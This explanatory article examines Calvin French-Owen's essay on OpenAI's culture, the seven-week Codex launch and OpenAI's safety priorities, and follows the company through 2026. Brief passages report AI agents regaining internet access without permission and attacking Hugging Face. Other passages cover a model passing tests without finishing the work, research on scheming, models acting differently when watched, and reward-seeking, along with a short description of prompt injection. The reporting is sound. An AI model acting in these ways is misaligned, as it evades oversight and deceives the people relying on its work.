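# Calvin French-Owen's account of OpenAI's culture and safety work

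## Who Calvin French-Owen is and what he could see

Calvin French-Owen is a software engineer and entrepreneur who co-founded the data company Segment and later worked at OpenAI, from May 2024 to June 2025. There he helped launch Codex, an AI agent that carries out programming tasks by itself, running commands and editing files. On 15 July 2025, three weeks after leaving, he published an essay about working there, *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), on his website. He described how staff chose their projects, how the company guarded information and where its safety work was concentrated. The same day, the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) wrote in a note, also called *Reflections on OpenAI*, that he had not seen such detail about the company's internal culture anywhere else.

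### From Segment to OpenAI

French-Owen studied computer science at MIT and became Segment's chief technology officer, according to the speaker biography in AI Council's *Calvin French-Owen on the Future of Agentic Coding*. He and three co-founders ran the company from 2011 to 2020. Segment's software combines a business's customer data, which is usually scattered across many systems, into a single record. The communications company Twilio (2020) announced on 2 November 2020 that it had completed its purchase of Segment for about $3.2 billion in stock. French-Owen then volunteered on vaccine distribution, as he recounts on his personal website, and worked as a visiting partner with the summer 2021 group of startups at Y Combinator, an investor that coaches very young companies.

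French-Owen came to OpenAI after a decade of selling software to businesses. Much of what struck him there, such as the press attention and the habit of measuring every product in individual subscriptions, stood out in comparison with Segment.

French-Owen was apprehensive about joining OpenAI, where he would have a boss again, and he kept the move fairly quiet in case it did not work out. He says he wanted to get a feel for how AI models are trained and where their abilities were heading, learn from good colleagues, and launch a great product. He was a product engineer, and he does not list safety among his reasons for taking the job. Nothing in his career before or since suggests that it was one.

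His first project was an internal tool similar to ChatGPT's connectors, which let the chatbot search a user's files and messages in other services. He spent most of his last three months on Codex, which a small team built in a seven-week sprint. According to OpenAI's launch announcement of 16 May, *Introducing Codex* (2025), a user assigns a task and the agent works on it in an isolated cloud environment that already holds a copy of the user's code. The agent finishes in one to thirty minutes, and the user can then review the result and turn it into a pull request, a proposed change to a shared body of code. French-Owen worked on this cloud version. OpenAI had released a separate tool, Codex CLI, a month earlier for programmers to run on their own machines.

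French-Owen describes himself as one engineer in a senior team on Codex and gives the title of Codex lead to a colleague, Andrey. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2025) described a larger role when advertising a talk French-Owen gave that November, writing that French-Owen "helped lead the launch".

### The company he joined

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. Its declared goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do the full range of human intellectual work. By the time French-Owen left, it also ran ChatGPT, one of the most widely used consumer products in the world. *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* (Shibu, 2025) put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. By 2026, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, in the business newsletter Stratechery, was discussing whether a billion users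 might be a disadvantage.

OpenAI had a little over 1,000 employees when French-Owen arrived and more than 3,000 a year later. By then, he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues. He divides the company into research, which develops the models; applied, which builds products on them; and go-to-market (GTM), which sells them. These groups worked to very different time horizons. Some teams sprinted constantly, while others oversaw the training of a large model or worked at a steady pace, so he warns against treating any one person's experience as typical of OpenAI.

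French-Owen traces the differences between these groups to OpenAI's history. He writes that it "started like Los Alamos", the wartime laboratory in New Mexico where American scientists built the first atomic bombs. By his account, a group of scientists and tinkerers at the edge of their field happened to produce the most viral consumer app in history, and the organisation's ambitions later grew to include selling to companies and governments. Each stage brought in people with different goals. He thinks those who had worked there longer were more likely to see OpenAI as a research lab or as a non-profit working for the public good.

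Willison chose this passage to quote, and it is probably the most useful idea in the essay for an outsider because it gives one reason why two honest employees might describe the same company in incompatible ways. Together with French-Owen's figures on tenure, it also suggests that employees with the older view were a shrinking share of the staff, since roughly seven in ten had arrived after May 2024.

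The comparison to Los Alamos calls for some caution. Los Alamos had a single assignment from a government at war, and its scientists were building a weapon, but French-Owen discusses neither point. He seems to use the comparison only to evoke gifted researchers working apart from the world before they had customers. He joined OpenAI nine years after its founding and about eighteen months after ChatGPT appeared, so he must have relied on what colleagues told him about the early period.

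In July 2025, French-Owen called the path to AGI a "three-horse race" between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and he expected each to take a route that suited its origins. OpenAI was strong in consumer products and Anthropic in selling to businesses, while Google had dependable computing infrastructure and a lot of data. In a footnote, he mentioned the strengths of other competitors but thought they all had catching up to do. Meta had just made some big hires, and Elon Musk's company xAI had released Grok 4, which did well on standard tests. The startups of two former OpenAI leaders, Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, had talented staff.

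He made this judgement after working at one of the three and following the others as rivals. His choice of coding models a year later is at least consistent with it. In August 2026 he turned first to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when writing code, although among small, cheap models he also thought well of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

### "Safety" and "alignment" in an AI company

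Two words need care before anyone can weigh what French-Owen writes about OpenAI's priorities, because AI companies use both of them loosely.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Alignment researchers worry most about systems capable enough to pursue some other aim without anyone noticing. In product work, the word can mean something much more modest. The section "Aligning to human preferences" in OpenAI's announcement of Codex is about coding style. The company trained codex-1, the model inside the agent, to write changes that human programmers would find clean and ready to review.

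"Safety" has other uses too. In the same announcement, OpenAI uses it for the user's ability to check the agent's work against logs and test results. The company also describes training the agent to refuse requests for malicious software and running it in a sealed container with no internet access. On 3 June, less than three weeks after the launch, OpenAI began letting users switch internet access on. The accompanying safety document, published on launch day, is OpenAI's addendum to its o3 and o4-mini system card (2025). A system card is the report in which an AI company sets out a model's risks and how it tested for them. Elsewhere in the same companies, "safety" also describes the work of people who study whether a future AI system might seek power or resist correction.

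A company can truthfully say that many of its people work on safety without specifying what they do. French-Owen recognizes this ambiguity and separates practical risks, such as abuse and self-harm, from theoretical ones, such as an AI system that seeks power. He says which he saw more work on.

### Why he wrote the essay

French-Owen says he wrote the account because there was a lot of "smoke and noise" about OpenAI but very little first-hand description of what it felt like to work there. He wanted to record his impressions while they were fresh, and he promised not to reveal trade secrets.

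French-Owen modeled his account on Nabeel Qureshi's *Reflections on Palantir* (2024), an essay by a former engineer at Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for armies, spy agencies and police forces as well as ordinary businesses. Each writer had left a company with a poor public reputation, thought outsiders misunderstood it, and tried to explain it through its habits and its people. Qureshi had named OpenAI and Anthropic as two of the few companies that matched Palantir's mix of intellectual ambition and fierce competitiveness.

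The differences between the two accounts are more useful for judging French-Owen's. Qureshi spent eight years at Palantir, working from London, Silicon Valley and Washington, including a year inside an Airbus factory in Toulouse. French-Owen spent a little over a year at OpenAI. Qureshi also devotes a long section to whether the work was morally right. He sorts Palantir's customers into morally neutral, plainly good and grey, and argues that engineers should not simply refuse to work with the grey ones, though he admits that this reasoning can become an excuse for doing whatever the powerful want. French-Owen does not attempt a similar analysis of OpenAI. He gives safety one paragraph, between one praising the company for making its models widely available and another on how hard it was to get company merchandise. That paragraph should be given only the weight of a passing observation by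 someone writing about culture.

He writes that there was no personal drama behind his departure and that he was deeply conflicted about leaving. He had found it hard to go from founding a company to being an employee in an organisation of 3,000, and he wanted a fresh start. He thought the quality of the work might one day draw him back. Near the top of his account, he says that the views are his own, that OpenAI is a big place, and that he is describing his "little window into it".

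### What the window showed

His account is strongest on engineering. He worked in OpenAI's shared codebase every day, used its cloud services, and helped forecast how much computing capacity Codex would need. He worked on a major launch from the first lines of code to the morning of release. His descriptions of duplicated software libraries and slow automated tests come from firsthand experience.

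He could also follow a lot of internal discussion, because almost all communication at OpenAI took place on the messaging service Slack. He received only about ten emails while he was there. Senior executives, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the president, Greg Brockman, posted on Slack regularly, so a product engineer could see how they reacted to events. But the company kept several Slack workspaces with different permissions and guarded its financial figures more closely. He claims only a high-level understanding of how large models are trained.

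He could not see board decisions and does not write about them. He was also not at the company in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and took him back within days. He still attributes about 70% of leadership departures to growth alone, arguing that almost every leader's job had changed drastically within two or three years. The explanation is plausible, but the number is a guess, and he gives no cases to support it.

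Most safety research was out of his sight too, which probably skewed his impression of the safety work as a whole. A team about to release a product has to deal with the colleagues who test it for misuse. Codex needed training to refuse malware requests and a set of safety evaluations before release. A launch wouldn't bring an engineer on that team into regular contact with someone studying whether a much more capable system might one day deceive its makers. Work on practical risks would therefore have looked larger to him even if the two efforts had been equal. His wording allows for this, since he writes of what he saw and of his own viewpoint.

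His thinking about risk also came from building products. In February 2025, while still at OpenAI, he published a post called "Upsides and Downsides", in which he argued that most AI models were impressive but handled uncertainty and hostile inputs too poorly for a mature business to trust them fully. Many would excel at reasoning tests, he wrote, but you still would not give them a credit card. He thought the problem with AI models was unreliability, and the solution was the kind of work that turns a demonstration into a product.

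### Since leaving

French-Owen has kept writing, mostly about coding agents, and has worked largely on his own. In August 2025 he published an admiring study of Claude Code, Anthropic's rival to Codex, and noted that he was biased towards his former employer. By January 2026 he was building an app called Tacit. In February he discussed coding agents on a podcast from his old colleagues at Y Combinator, *We're All Addicted To Claude Code* (2026). That month he also described himself on his site as a solo engineer. In a July post, he mentioned potential customers.

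None of these posts deals with OpenAI's safety work, so the single paragraph from July 2025 remains his only published account of it. He does return to one of the practical risks, prompt injection, from the user's side. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material an AI system reads so that the system obeys the attacker. In February 2026 he named it as one of two barriers to leaving agents at work around the clock. He wrote that he did not really trust them to run overnight with their permission checks switched off, and that he had seen no great answer to prompt injection. *Small Models Have Arrived* (2026), dated 26 August and still the newest post on his site in November, also lists protection against prompt injection among the work needed before businesses can rely on cheap models.

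## How projects were chosen, and how Codex was built in seven weeks

OpenAI roughly tripled in size while French-Owen was there, and he begins his description of its culture with this growth. He writes that everything breaks when a company grows that fast, including internal communication, reporting lines, hiring and the way it releases products.

His figures allow a rough estimate of how many people left. About 1,000 employees were there before him. A year later, he was in the top 30% of a staff of 3,000 by length of service, or among the 900 or so longest-serving employees, which suggests that about a tenth of the earlier staff had left. But the figures are rounded, and small changes alter the estimate a lot. Starting with 1,100 people would mean that nearly a fifth had left, while a final staff of 3,300 would mean that almost nobody had. The figures give a clearer picture of hiring. About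 2,100 of the 3,000 had arrived after him, or some forty a week.

### Starting without permission

Soon after joining, French-Owen asked about the roadmap for the next quarter. Colleagues told him there wasn't one, although he adds that there is now. He describes OpenAI as "incredibly bottoms-up, especially in research", meaning that staff started projects themselves without waiting for a central plan. The argument for this was that nobody could tell in advance which ideas would succeed.

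A project usually began with a few people building a prototype without asking anyone. If it looked promising, others joined and a team formed around it. Unconnected teams often arrived at the same idea, and French-Owen's first project ran in parallel with similar work on ChatGPT. Once the company chose a direction, it committed fully, but it could change course quickly when it got new information. He had valued that habit at Segment and thought Google had lost it.

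Leaders rose mainly by having good ideas and carrying them out. Many very capable leaders were poor at office politics or at presenting to the whole company, and French-Owen thought this held them back less than it would have elsewhere. He noticed this changing as OpenAI hired more senior leaders from outside, and he generally approved.

Researchers had the most freedom. Andrey, the Codex lead, told French-Owen to think of each one as a "mini-executive" who picks a problem and sees how it turns out. Anyone who wanted a particular problem solved usually had to make a researcher curious about it. French-Owen calls this "nerd-sniping", programmers' slang for catching someone clever with a puzzle they can't leave alone. If researchers thought a problem was boring or already solved, they probably wouldn't work on it.

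French-Owen makes that last remark in passing, but it points to a serious weakness. Curiosity may lead researchers to discoveries, but it is a poor guide to work that someone has to do reliably, such as repeated testing, maintenance and some safety research. He does mention a partial remedy. The best research managers could connect many separate efforts and combine them in one large training run, but there were very few such managers.

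Researchers could start projects on their own authority, but somebody had to decide which projects got GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. French-Owen says most ideas in model training begin as small experiments, and the promising ones go into a bigger run. Bigger runs need a great many GPUs, and he says nearly every other expense was a rounding error compared with the cost of GPUs. One niche feature of Codex cost as much in GPUs as Segment's entire infrastructure. He says very little about how leaders decided which projects got them.

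### What it did to the code

Engineers worked in much the same way. OpenAI had no central committee for software architecture, so whichever team planned to do the work usually decided how to do it, an approach French-Owen sums up as "Code wins". He saw about half a dozen libraries for jobs such as managing task queues or running agent loops, in which a model repeatedly acts and uses the result to choose its next action. Nobody enforced a common style across the company's mostly Python codebase. It contained both software that Google veterans had designed for enormous scale and throwaway notebooks written by new PhDs.

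French-Owen said the main backend program had become "a bit of a dumping ground". The automated checks on the shared code broke more often than he thought an outsider would expect, and tests could take about 30 minutes on GPUs even when run in parallel.

French-Owen blames these last problems on rapid hiring and a shortage of tools, and says internal teams were working hard on them. He links the duplicate libraries to teams making their own decisions. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, probably contributed too. OpenAI ran everything on it, but he trusted only three of its services, and staff strongly preferred to build their own software.

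French-Owen came away thinking that a codebase needs more guardrails as more people contribute to it. Tools should work by default and be hard to misuse, and the main copy of the code should keep working. He plainly enjoyed working with few central rules, but these lessons support having at least some.

### The Codex sprint

Codex began with a goal OpenAI set in November 2024 to launch a coding agent in 2025. By February, staff were using several internal tools to great effect, and the company faced growing pressure from new products that let people build software by describing what they wanted. French-Owen recalls three or four Codex prototypes before the company decided to push for a launch. Two teams then merged, which he calls slightly chaotic, and the sprint began. The team launched Codex on 16 May, seven weeks after writing the first lines of code, which puts the start in late March.

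The team had about eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two go-to-market people and a product manager. When they needed help to meet the launch date, they asked ChatGPT's engineering managers, and two experienced engineers were ready to start the next day. French-Owen worked until 11 or midnight most nights, was back in the office at seven in the morning, and worked most weekends. He says it was probably the hardest he had worked in nearly a decade.

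The Codex team built the software that gives each task its own sealed workspace and found ways to download customers' code faster. They also trained a custom version of a model to edit code, handled operations in Git, the standard system for tracking changes to software, and designed a new interface. French-Owen also lists internet access, although that came only after the launch. The launch was announced at eight in the morning. Five of the team had stayed until four that morning to deploy OpenAI's main backend program, which took several hours.

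Seven weeks was very fast, even though other staff had already built prototypes. French-Owen acknowledges in a footnote that the launch also depended on OpenAI's existing infrastructure, its reinforcement learning teams and its work on human data. ChatGPT provided an audience, and he had never seen a product gain so many users so quickly just by appearing in a sidebar.

Codex is only partly an example of bottom-up work. The company set the goal, staff explored several ways to meet it, and a decision to merge two teams and launch ended most of the exploration. French-Owen thinks the project would have failed without such a senior group. He writes that they needed little direction but a fair amount of coordination.

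### The bet on working alone

At the time, Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude Code kept the programmer closely involved. The Codex team bet instead on letting users hand over a task and wait for the pull request, much as they would with a colleague. Users could also start several tasks at once and compare the results, which French-Owen considered the biggest difference from other tools.

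In August 2025, French-Owen explained why the team had not wanted users to steer the agent. The model was surprisingly good at recovering from its own failures, and it performed much better with more freedom. But users who saw only the finished work had less reason to trust it. As a compromise, Codex showed the commands the agent had run and the results of its tests. He later thought Claude Code's to-do list, where the agent ticked off each item as it finished, was much easier to follow.

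He had called the design a gamble from the start. In July 2025, models could work alone for minutes but not yet for hours, and even the team was unsure what the models could do.

### What 630,000 pull requests measure

To show the product's impact, French-Owen cites a public tally of pull requests from different coding agents. It lists 630,000 from Codex in the 53 days after launch, or about 11,900 a day. He calculates that this is about 78,000 for each of the eight engineers who built it. For the whole team of 17, the figure is about 37,000 per person.

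The total is good evidence of heavy use. It covers only public code, not companies' private work, and French-Owen invites readers to guess how much larger the full number was. Users could review the agent's work first, so someone probably judged many of these requests worth submitting.

A pull request is only a proposal, and French-Owen does not say how many the code's owners accepted, how large the changes were or whether they worked. A one-word correction counts as much as a new feature, and three attempts at the same problem count as three requests. Comparing agents is harder still, because an agent that opened a request at the start of every task would have a higher count for the same useful work. Dividing the total by the number of engineers adds little, since the work of building Codex did not grow with each request, and the resulting figure mostly reflects the reach of ChatGPT.

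### Freedom or lack of direction

In an online discussion of the essay among programmers, one reader argued that a bottom-up company without a roadmap leaves some employees without direction or clear ownership of any work. The same reader thought that a company that acts fast and changes course easily could look to its lower-level employees as if its executives had no consistent vision.

French-Owen's account partly supports this objection. Several teams built the same thing, and most of the Codex prototypes presumably never reached customers in their original form. He does not say what happened to the people who built them. He was also unusually well suited to such a place, because he had run a company and knew how to find work for himself. And he spent his last months on a project that leaders backed. Someone straight out of university, or someone whose prototype wasn't chosen, might have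 described the same year differently.

Tangermann's *Panicked OpenAI Execs Cutting Projects as Walls Close In* relayed a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report in which current and former staff said that OpenAI had lost much of its focus in 2025 and that its structure had become a mess. French-Owen, who was there for the first half of that year, saw the company try to compete in dozens of areas, from hardware to image generation. He called it fertile ground for anyone with an idea.

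OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, conceded part of the point in September 2026, when he told Stratechery that a couple of years earlier the company had a lot of "management debt" and needed to grow up. French-Owen arrived at roughly that time and found no roadmap. Brockman said OpenAI had since done that work, but he was unlikely to say otherwise because he was helping to run the company.

The objection therefore seems right about the company as a whole, at least by 2025. How many individuals felt lost is harder to judge, because neither French-Owen nor the later reports give numbers. His description of the Codex team suggests the method worked best for small groups of experienced people who already agreed on the goal.

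### More direction from the top

OpenAI has grown much larger since French-Owen left. Tetley (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in Fortune on 21 March that it had about 4,500 employees and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year. Even if everyone who joined before French-Owen had stayed, they would have made up only about a fifth of the staff in March.

OpenAI's leaders have also taken firmer control of what people work on. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and told staff to improve ChatGPT even if other projects had to wait. The following month Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who had led work on AI reasoning, left after seven years. According to a Financial Times report relayed by The American Bazaar, he had wanted to study how models could keep learning without forgetting what they already knew, but the company repeatedly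 refused his requests for more resources. The same report described OpenAI moving computing power and staff from experimental projects to ChatGPT.

In March 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI executives were completing a major change of strategy (Arámburo, 2026, *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business*). Fidji Simo, who ran applications, told staff that she, Altman and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, were looking for areas to give lower priority. The company would concentrate on coding and business customers, and Simo warned against being "distracted by side quests". Peers, in *OpenAI, Musk and Focus*, described the approach OpenAI was giving up as "everything everywhere all at once".

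OpenAI reorganised in May to unify its products and put Brockman in charge of product strategy, according to a Wired report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Greg Brockman Officially Takes Control of Products at OpenAI* (2026). Simo left in July but stayed on as an adviser, and a source told Axios for *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) that Brockman was now "a founder in founder mode", meeting more teams and customers than ever. Brockman told Stratechery that with so much to do and too little computing power, the company had to focus and prune. It had cancelled its video product, Sora, for that reason. By 6 December, OpenAI reportedly wanted employees to put short-term revenue ahead of gaining users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026).

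French-Owen described a company that would try almost anything, but this no longer matches OpenAI's product strategy. The reports of these changes concern products, budgets and senior staff, so they do not show how individual researchers choose problems from week to week. The changes fit his observation that OpenAI changes direction quickly and then commits fully.

OpenAI chose to keep coding as one of its two central areas, and its *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) put weekly Codex users at 1.6 million in late February, more than triple the number at the start of the year. Yet Codex's fast launch had not put OpenAI ahead. Claude Code became a leading tool for developers, and Altman admitted to TIME that the company had made missteps in product direction and fallen behind in one part of its research, as eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) recounts. Brockman also saw some truth in the charge that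 OpenAI had been late to agents.

### How he revised the bet

French-Owen began to qualify his view of the Codex design within months of leaving OpenAI. In September 2025, he wrote that coding tools differ in when the programmer has to think. With the cloud version of Codex, users do most of their thinking at the end, when they judge the result. Claude Code encourages them to think more about the plan while the agent works, and Cursor requires frequent small decisions about changes to the code. He doubted that any one way of working would suit everyone. He thought models were then best at writing code from a clear plan and weakest at gathering the background they needed, so people could still help most at the beginning.

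By February 2026, French-Owen only occasionally used the web version of Codex, which he had helped launch. He did most of his work from the command line, where he could follow an agent more closely. He usually began with Claude Code, which he found better at planning, explaining code and using the tools on his computer. Then he switched to Codex to write the program, because its code had far fewer bugs. Claude's Opus model would sometimes build part of an interface and pass the tests without connecting it to the application. Codex was slower, mainly because it did less of the work in parallel, he thought. He was working on small new projects, so his comparison may not hold for a codebase the size of OpenAI's.

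He still had agents work alone. Before going to bed he tried to give Codex three or four tasks, so he could review the results in the morning. He also had agents check one another's code and no longer read every line himself. Better models had made the original idea more practical, though he now preferred a different way of working.

In June 2026, French-Owen compared how OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Fable 5 handled long tasks, given that a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Codex usually worked in one long thread and repeatedly condensed the earlier parts, which helped it retain small details. Fable 5 divided the job among many subordinate agents, each of which reported only what it judged relevant. That looked faster, but he suspected that it cost more because the agents repeated one another's work, and facts could be lost between agents. He compared the arrangement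 to a human organisation, in which everyone sees only part of the information. He expected both companies to eventually combine the two methods.

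## Which risks OpenAI's safety work addressed

French-Owen wrote his paragraph on safety to correct OpenAI's critics. He says safety is "more of a thing than you might guess" from reading Zvi Mowshowitz or LessWrong. Mowshowitz writes a long weekly AI newsletter and often criticises OpenAI. LessWrong is an online forum where many members believe advanced AI could wipe out humanity.

French-Owen reports that many people at OpenAI were developing safety systems. He saw more attention to practical risks than to theoretical ones, although some staff did work on the latter. Most of the safety work was not published, and he thinks OpenAI should release more of it.

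### What an engineer could see

As a product engineer, French-Owen could easily check some of these claims. He shared Slack with the people who built safety systems, and Codex had to pass safety tests before its launch, so he could tell that many people built them. He does not give their number or their share of the 3,000 employees. He could also have learned that some colleagues worked on theoretical risks by meeting a few of them or reading their posts.

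French-Owen's claim about which risks OpenAI focused on needs more evidence than he had. The best measures would be how many people worked on each kind of risk and how much computing power they got, and he gives neither. His job also brought him closer to the work on practical risks.

French-Owen's claim that most of the safety work was unpublished has a similar weakness. An employee could easily notice some unpublished work, but to judge the proportion he would need a fair idea of what all of OpenAI's safety researchers had done, including those he rarely met.

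French-Owen's comparison with LessWrong relies on a guess about what its readers believe. He may well be right that they underestimated the number of people working on safety. But many of them worried mainly about AI systems that seek power, and the rest of his paragraph gives some support to the view that OpenAI neglected that danger.

### Practical and theoretical risks

The practical risks French-Owen lists are hate speech, abuse, manipulation of political biases, bio-weapons, self-harm and prompt injection. The theoretical risks he lists are power-seeking and an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors so quickly that people can't keep up.

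In most of the risks French-Owen calls practical, a person does the harm using the AI system as a tool, while in the theoretical ones the danger comes from the system itself. He cannot be separating small harms from large ones, because he counts bio-weapons as a practical risk, and a pathogen made with a model's help could kill millions of people.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a December 2023 policy on catastrophic risks, grouped together risks that French-Owen separated. It covered biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and persuasion, as well as the ability of models to act autonomously. An employee working under the policy could therefore have worked on either kind of risk.

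The distinction still matters because the two kinds of danger need different defences. A company can reduce misuse by training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers and banning abusive customers. These measures mostly depend on the model doing what its developers trained it to do, and they offer much less protection if it has learned to pursue a different aim and behaves well only when it expects a test. A large staff working on misuse is therefore weak evidence that a company is prepared for a model that deceives it.

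Two of his examples don't fit the division well. A person in despair who talks to a chatbot is usually not trying to misuse it, and the harm may come from the chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. Prompt injection does involve an attacker, but the agent carries out the attack using access its owner gave it. Restricting that access would also limit the damage if an agent went wrong without an attacker.

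### How much of the work stayed unpublished

Soon after the essay appeared, Rauno Arike quoted the safety paragraph on LessWrong and asked what kept OpenAI from publishing more. Arike argued that Anthropic had shown a company could release most of its safety research without giving away the secrets of its models, and that doing the same would improve OpenAI's reputation. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a later post by a participant in the MATS research programme, names Leo Gao, who worked at OpenAI, and Steven Adler, who had worked there, among those who replied.

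Gao rejected the premise, writing that OpenAI had published most of its research on existential risk (the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future). He said the unpublished work was usually on the practical side and that there "just isn't that much xrisk stuff, period".

He attributed this to incentives. OpenAI cared more about getting improvements into the real world than about academic papers, and rewarded people accordingly. It also encouraged safety work that made its models more capable. Colleagues were confused when Gao told them he saw it as an advantage if a project didn't make models more capable. He expected fewer promotions and less respect for doing the alignment work he considered most important. Researchers at OpenAI tended to leave boring problems alone, so these rewards could easily decide whether anyone worked on a subject.

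Gao said he had never met resistance when he published research that drew attention to existential risk, but Adler had met resistance on several projects. Gao then acknowledged that he had probably been lucky, that others had probably been blocked, and that he was unusually willing to ignore incentives.

Gao's reply is better evidence about OpenAI's focus than French-Owen's remark. Gao did the kind of research that French-Owen saw only from a distance, and he had little to gain from telling outsiders that his employer did so little of it. His reply also qualifies French-Owen's claim that most safety work went unpublished. That claim was probably right, but only because most of the work concerned practical risks. OpenAI probably did not have a large body of unpublished research on power-seeking AI.

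Adler's experience makes this less certain. If managers discouraged some papers, part of the small amount of research on existential risk may have stayed private. Other projects may never have started, so estimates of unpublished work would miss them.

*On closed-door AI safety research* includes accounts from two more former employees. A policy researcher said that getting permission to publish at OpenAI had become harder over several years, especially for anyone describing a problem without a solution. A former member of the technical staff remembered the Superalignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in 2024, as mostly free to publish. The two did different work, perhaps at different times, so both accounts could be right.

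The post also suggests that a company might deliberately withhold useful safety research to sell itself as the only safe supplier, or to be the first to comply when laws became stricter. But the author thinks ordinary reasons, such as the time it takes to write a good paper, probably explain most unpublished work, and is much more confident that companies hold research back than about their reasons. OpenAI was not the only company doing so; the Financial Times had reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months.

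There are also good reasons for secrecy, especially for the practical risks. A detailed account of how OpenAI stops people from getting help with a bioweapon could show them how to get around those safeguards. French-Owen does not discuss this when he says the company should publish more. His advice works better for test results and general methods than for the details of safeguards.

Mowshowitz responded within days in *AI #125*, since the essay had mentioned him by name. He was glad to hear French-Owen's impression and found it believable that OpenAI did a lot of safety work it had not published. But he could not judge work he had not seen, and he thought keeping it private risked reducing its value. He also wrote that "their safety focus is not my safety focus". French-Owen had answered a complaint about how much safety work OpenAI did, while Mowshowitz cared more about which dangers the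 work addressed. The two men hardly disagreed about which dangers those were.

### Why safety staff left

In a footnote, French-Owen attributes about 70% of leaders' departures to their jobs having changed, and he warns against reading drama into them. Several safety staff gave quite different reasons for leaving.

French-Owen joined OpenAI in May 2024, the same month that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. They led the Superalignment team, which was researching how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than humans. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing resources. According to Lawfare, Leike said after resigning that the team had been struggling to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately after the resignations.

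In August, Fortune (2024) named eight other researchers who had worked on the safety of future AGI systems and had left, including John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. Miles Brundage, the senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned that October after more than six years, and OpenAI disbanded his team. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reported his view that OpenAI was not ready for the technology it was trying to build. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage, left about a month later and cited his departure and the end of the team among her reasons. Adler had also left by January 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported his warning that AI companies were taking a risky gamble in the race to AGI.

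These cases do not disprove the footnote. It covers leaders throughout the company, and many of the people who left safety teams were not leaders. People who resign on principle are also more likely to explain themselves in public than people who are tired of a job that has become too big for them, so nobody can calculate a percentage from the public explanations.

But the footnote does not fit the safety teams well. Leike complained about priorities and computing power. Brundage's job had changed if OpenAI was disbanding his team, but the company's growth hardly explains that decision. Aleksander Mądry, who ran the Preparedness team until OpenAI reassigned him in 2024, is closer to the pattern French-Owen describes.

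Later disputes involved practical risks too. In February 2026, the newsletter Memorandum relayed reports that OpenAI had dismissed a vice president of product policy after disagreements over a planned "adult mode", and that the researcher Zoe Hitzig had resigned over the company's approach to advertising. OpenAI had also disbanded its Mission Alignment team.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on the safety team, resigned in October 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson thought trial and error had served OpenAI well but no longer worked with such capable systems. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and layers of backup so that one mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing,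 and ensuring its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

Robinson called his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices, and French-Owen thought much the same of them. But French-Owen admired OpenAI's "launching spirit", while Robinson believed that rushing from one launch to the next kept the company from taking enough care.

OpenAI also fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety staff around the start of that month. The company said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an attack by its own AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside research organisation that OpenAI had asked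 to audit the incident.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives the different accounts of the firings. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, which he considered his job. Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to that email for recruiting and had not removed the access when she asked. OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but gave no details, and it did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. Too little evidence is public to say who is right. Because these were dismissals, they are little evidence of why other people chose to leave.

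### Dangers from the models themselves

The word "theoretical" describes these risks less accurately now than it did in July 2025. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained to work on long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before letting some staff use the model again. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack regained access to the internet without permission and carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend.

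In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. This is good evidence that work on the models' own behaviour could now stop a release. French-Owen mentions no such case from his time at OpenAI.

OpenAI has also published more on these dangers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists three joint projects with the company. One tested training meant to stop models from scheming, or secretly working against their developers. Another examined how models behave differently when they know they are being tested or watched. The third found that, as training progressed, models could increasingly favour whatever would score well with the system grading them over what users had asked for. French-Owen had wanted OpenAI to release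 more safety work, and it did so with these projects, though outsiders still cannot tell how much remains private.

Some of this work had begun before he left. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a July 2025 survey that METR and Apollo Research were among the outside organisations that had tested its o3 model. That fits his statement that some people were working on theoretical risks.

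A larger scheme followed on 16 November 2026. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside. All four projects concern the behaviour of the AI system itself, which French-Owen had said was not the focus:

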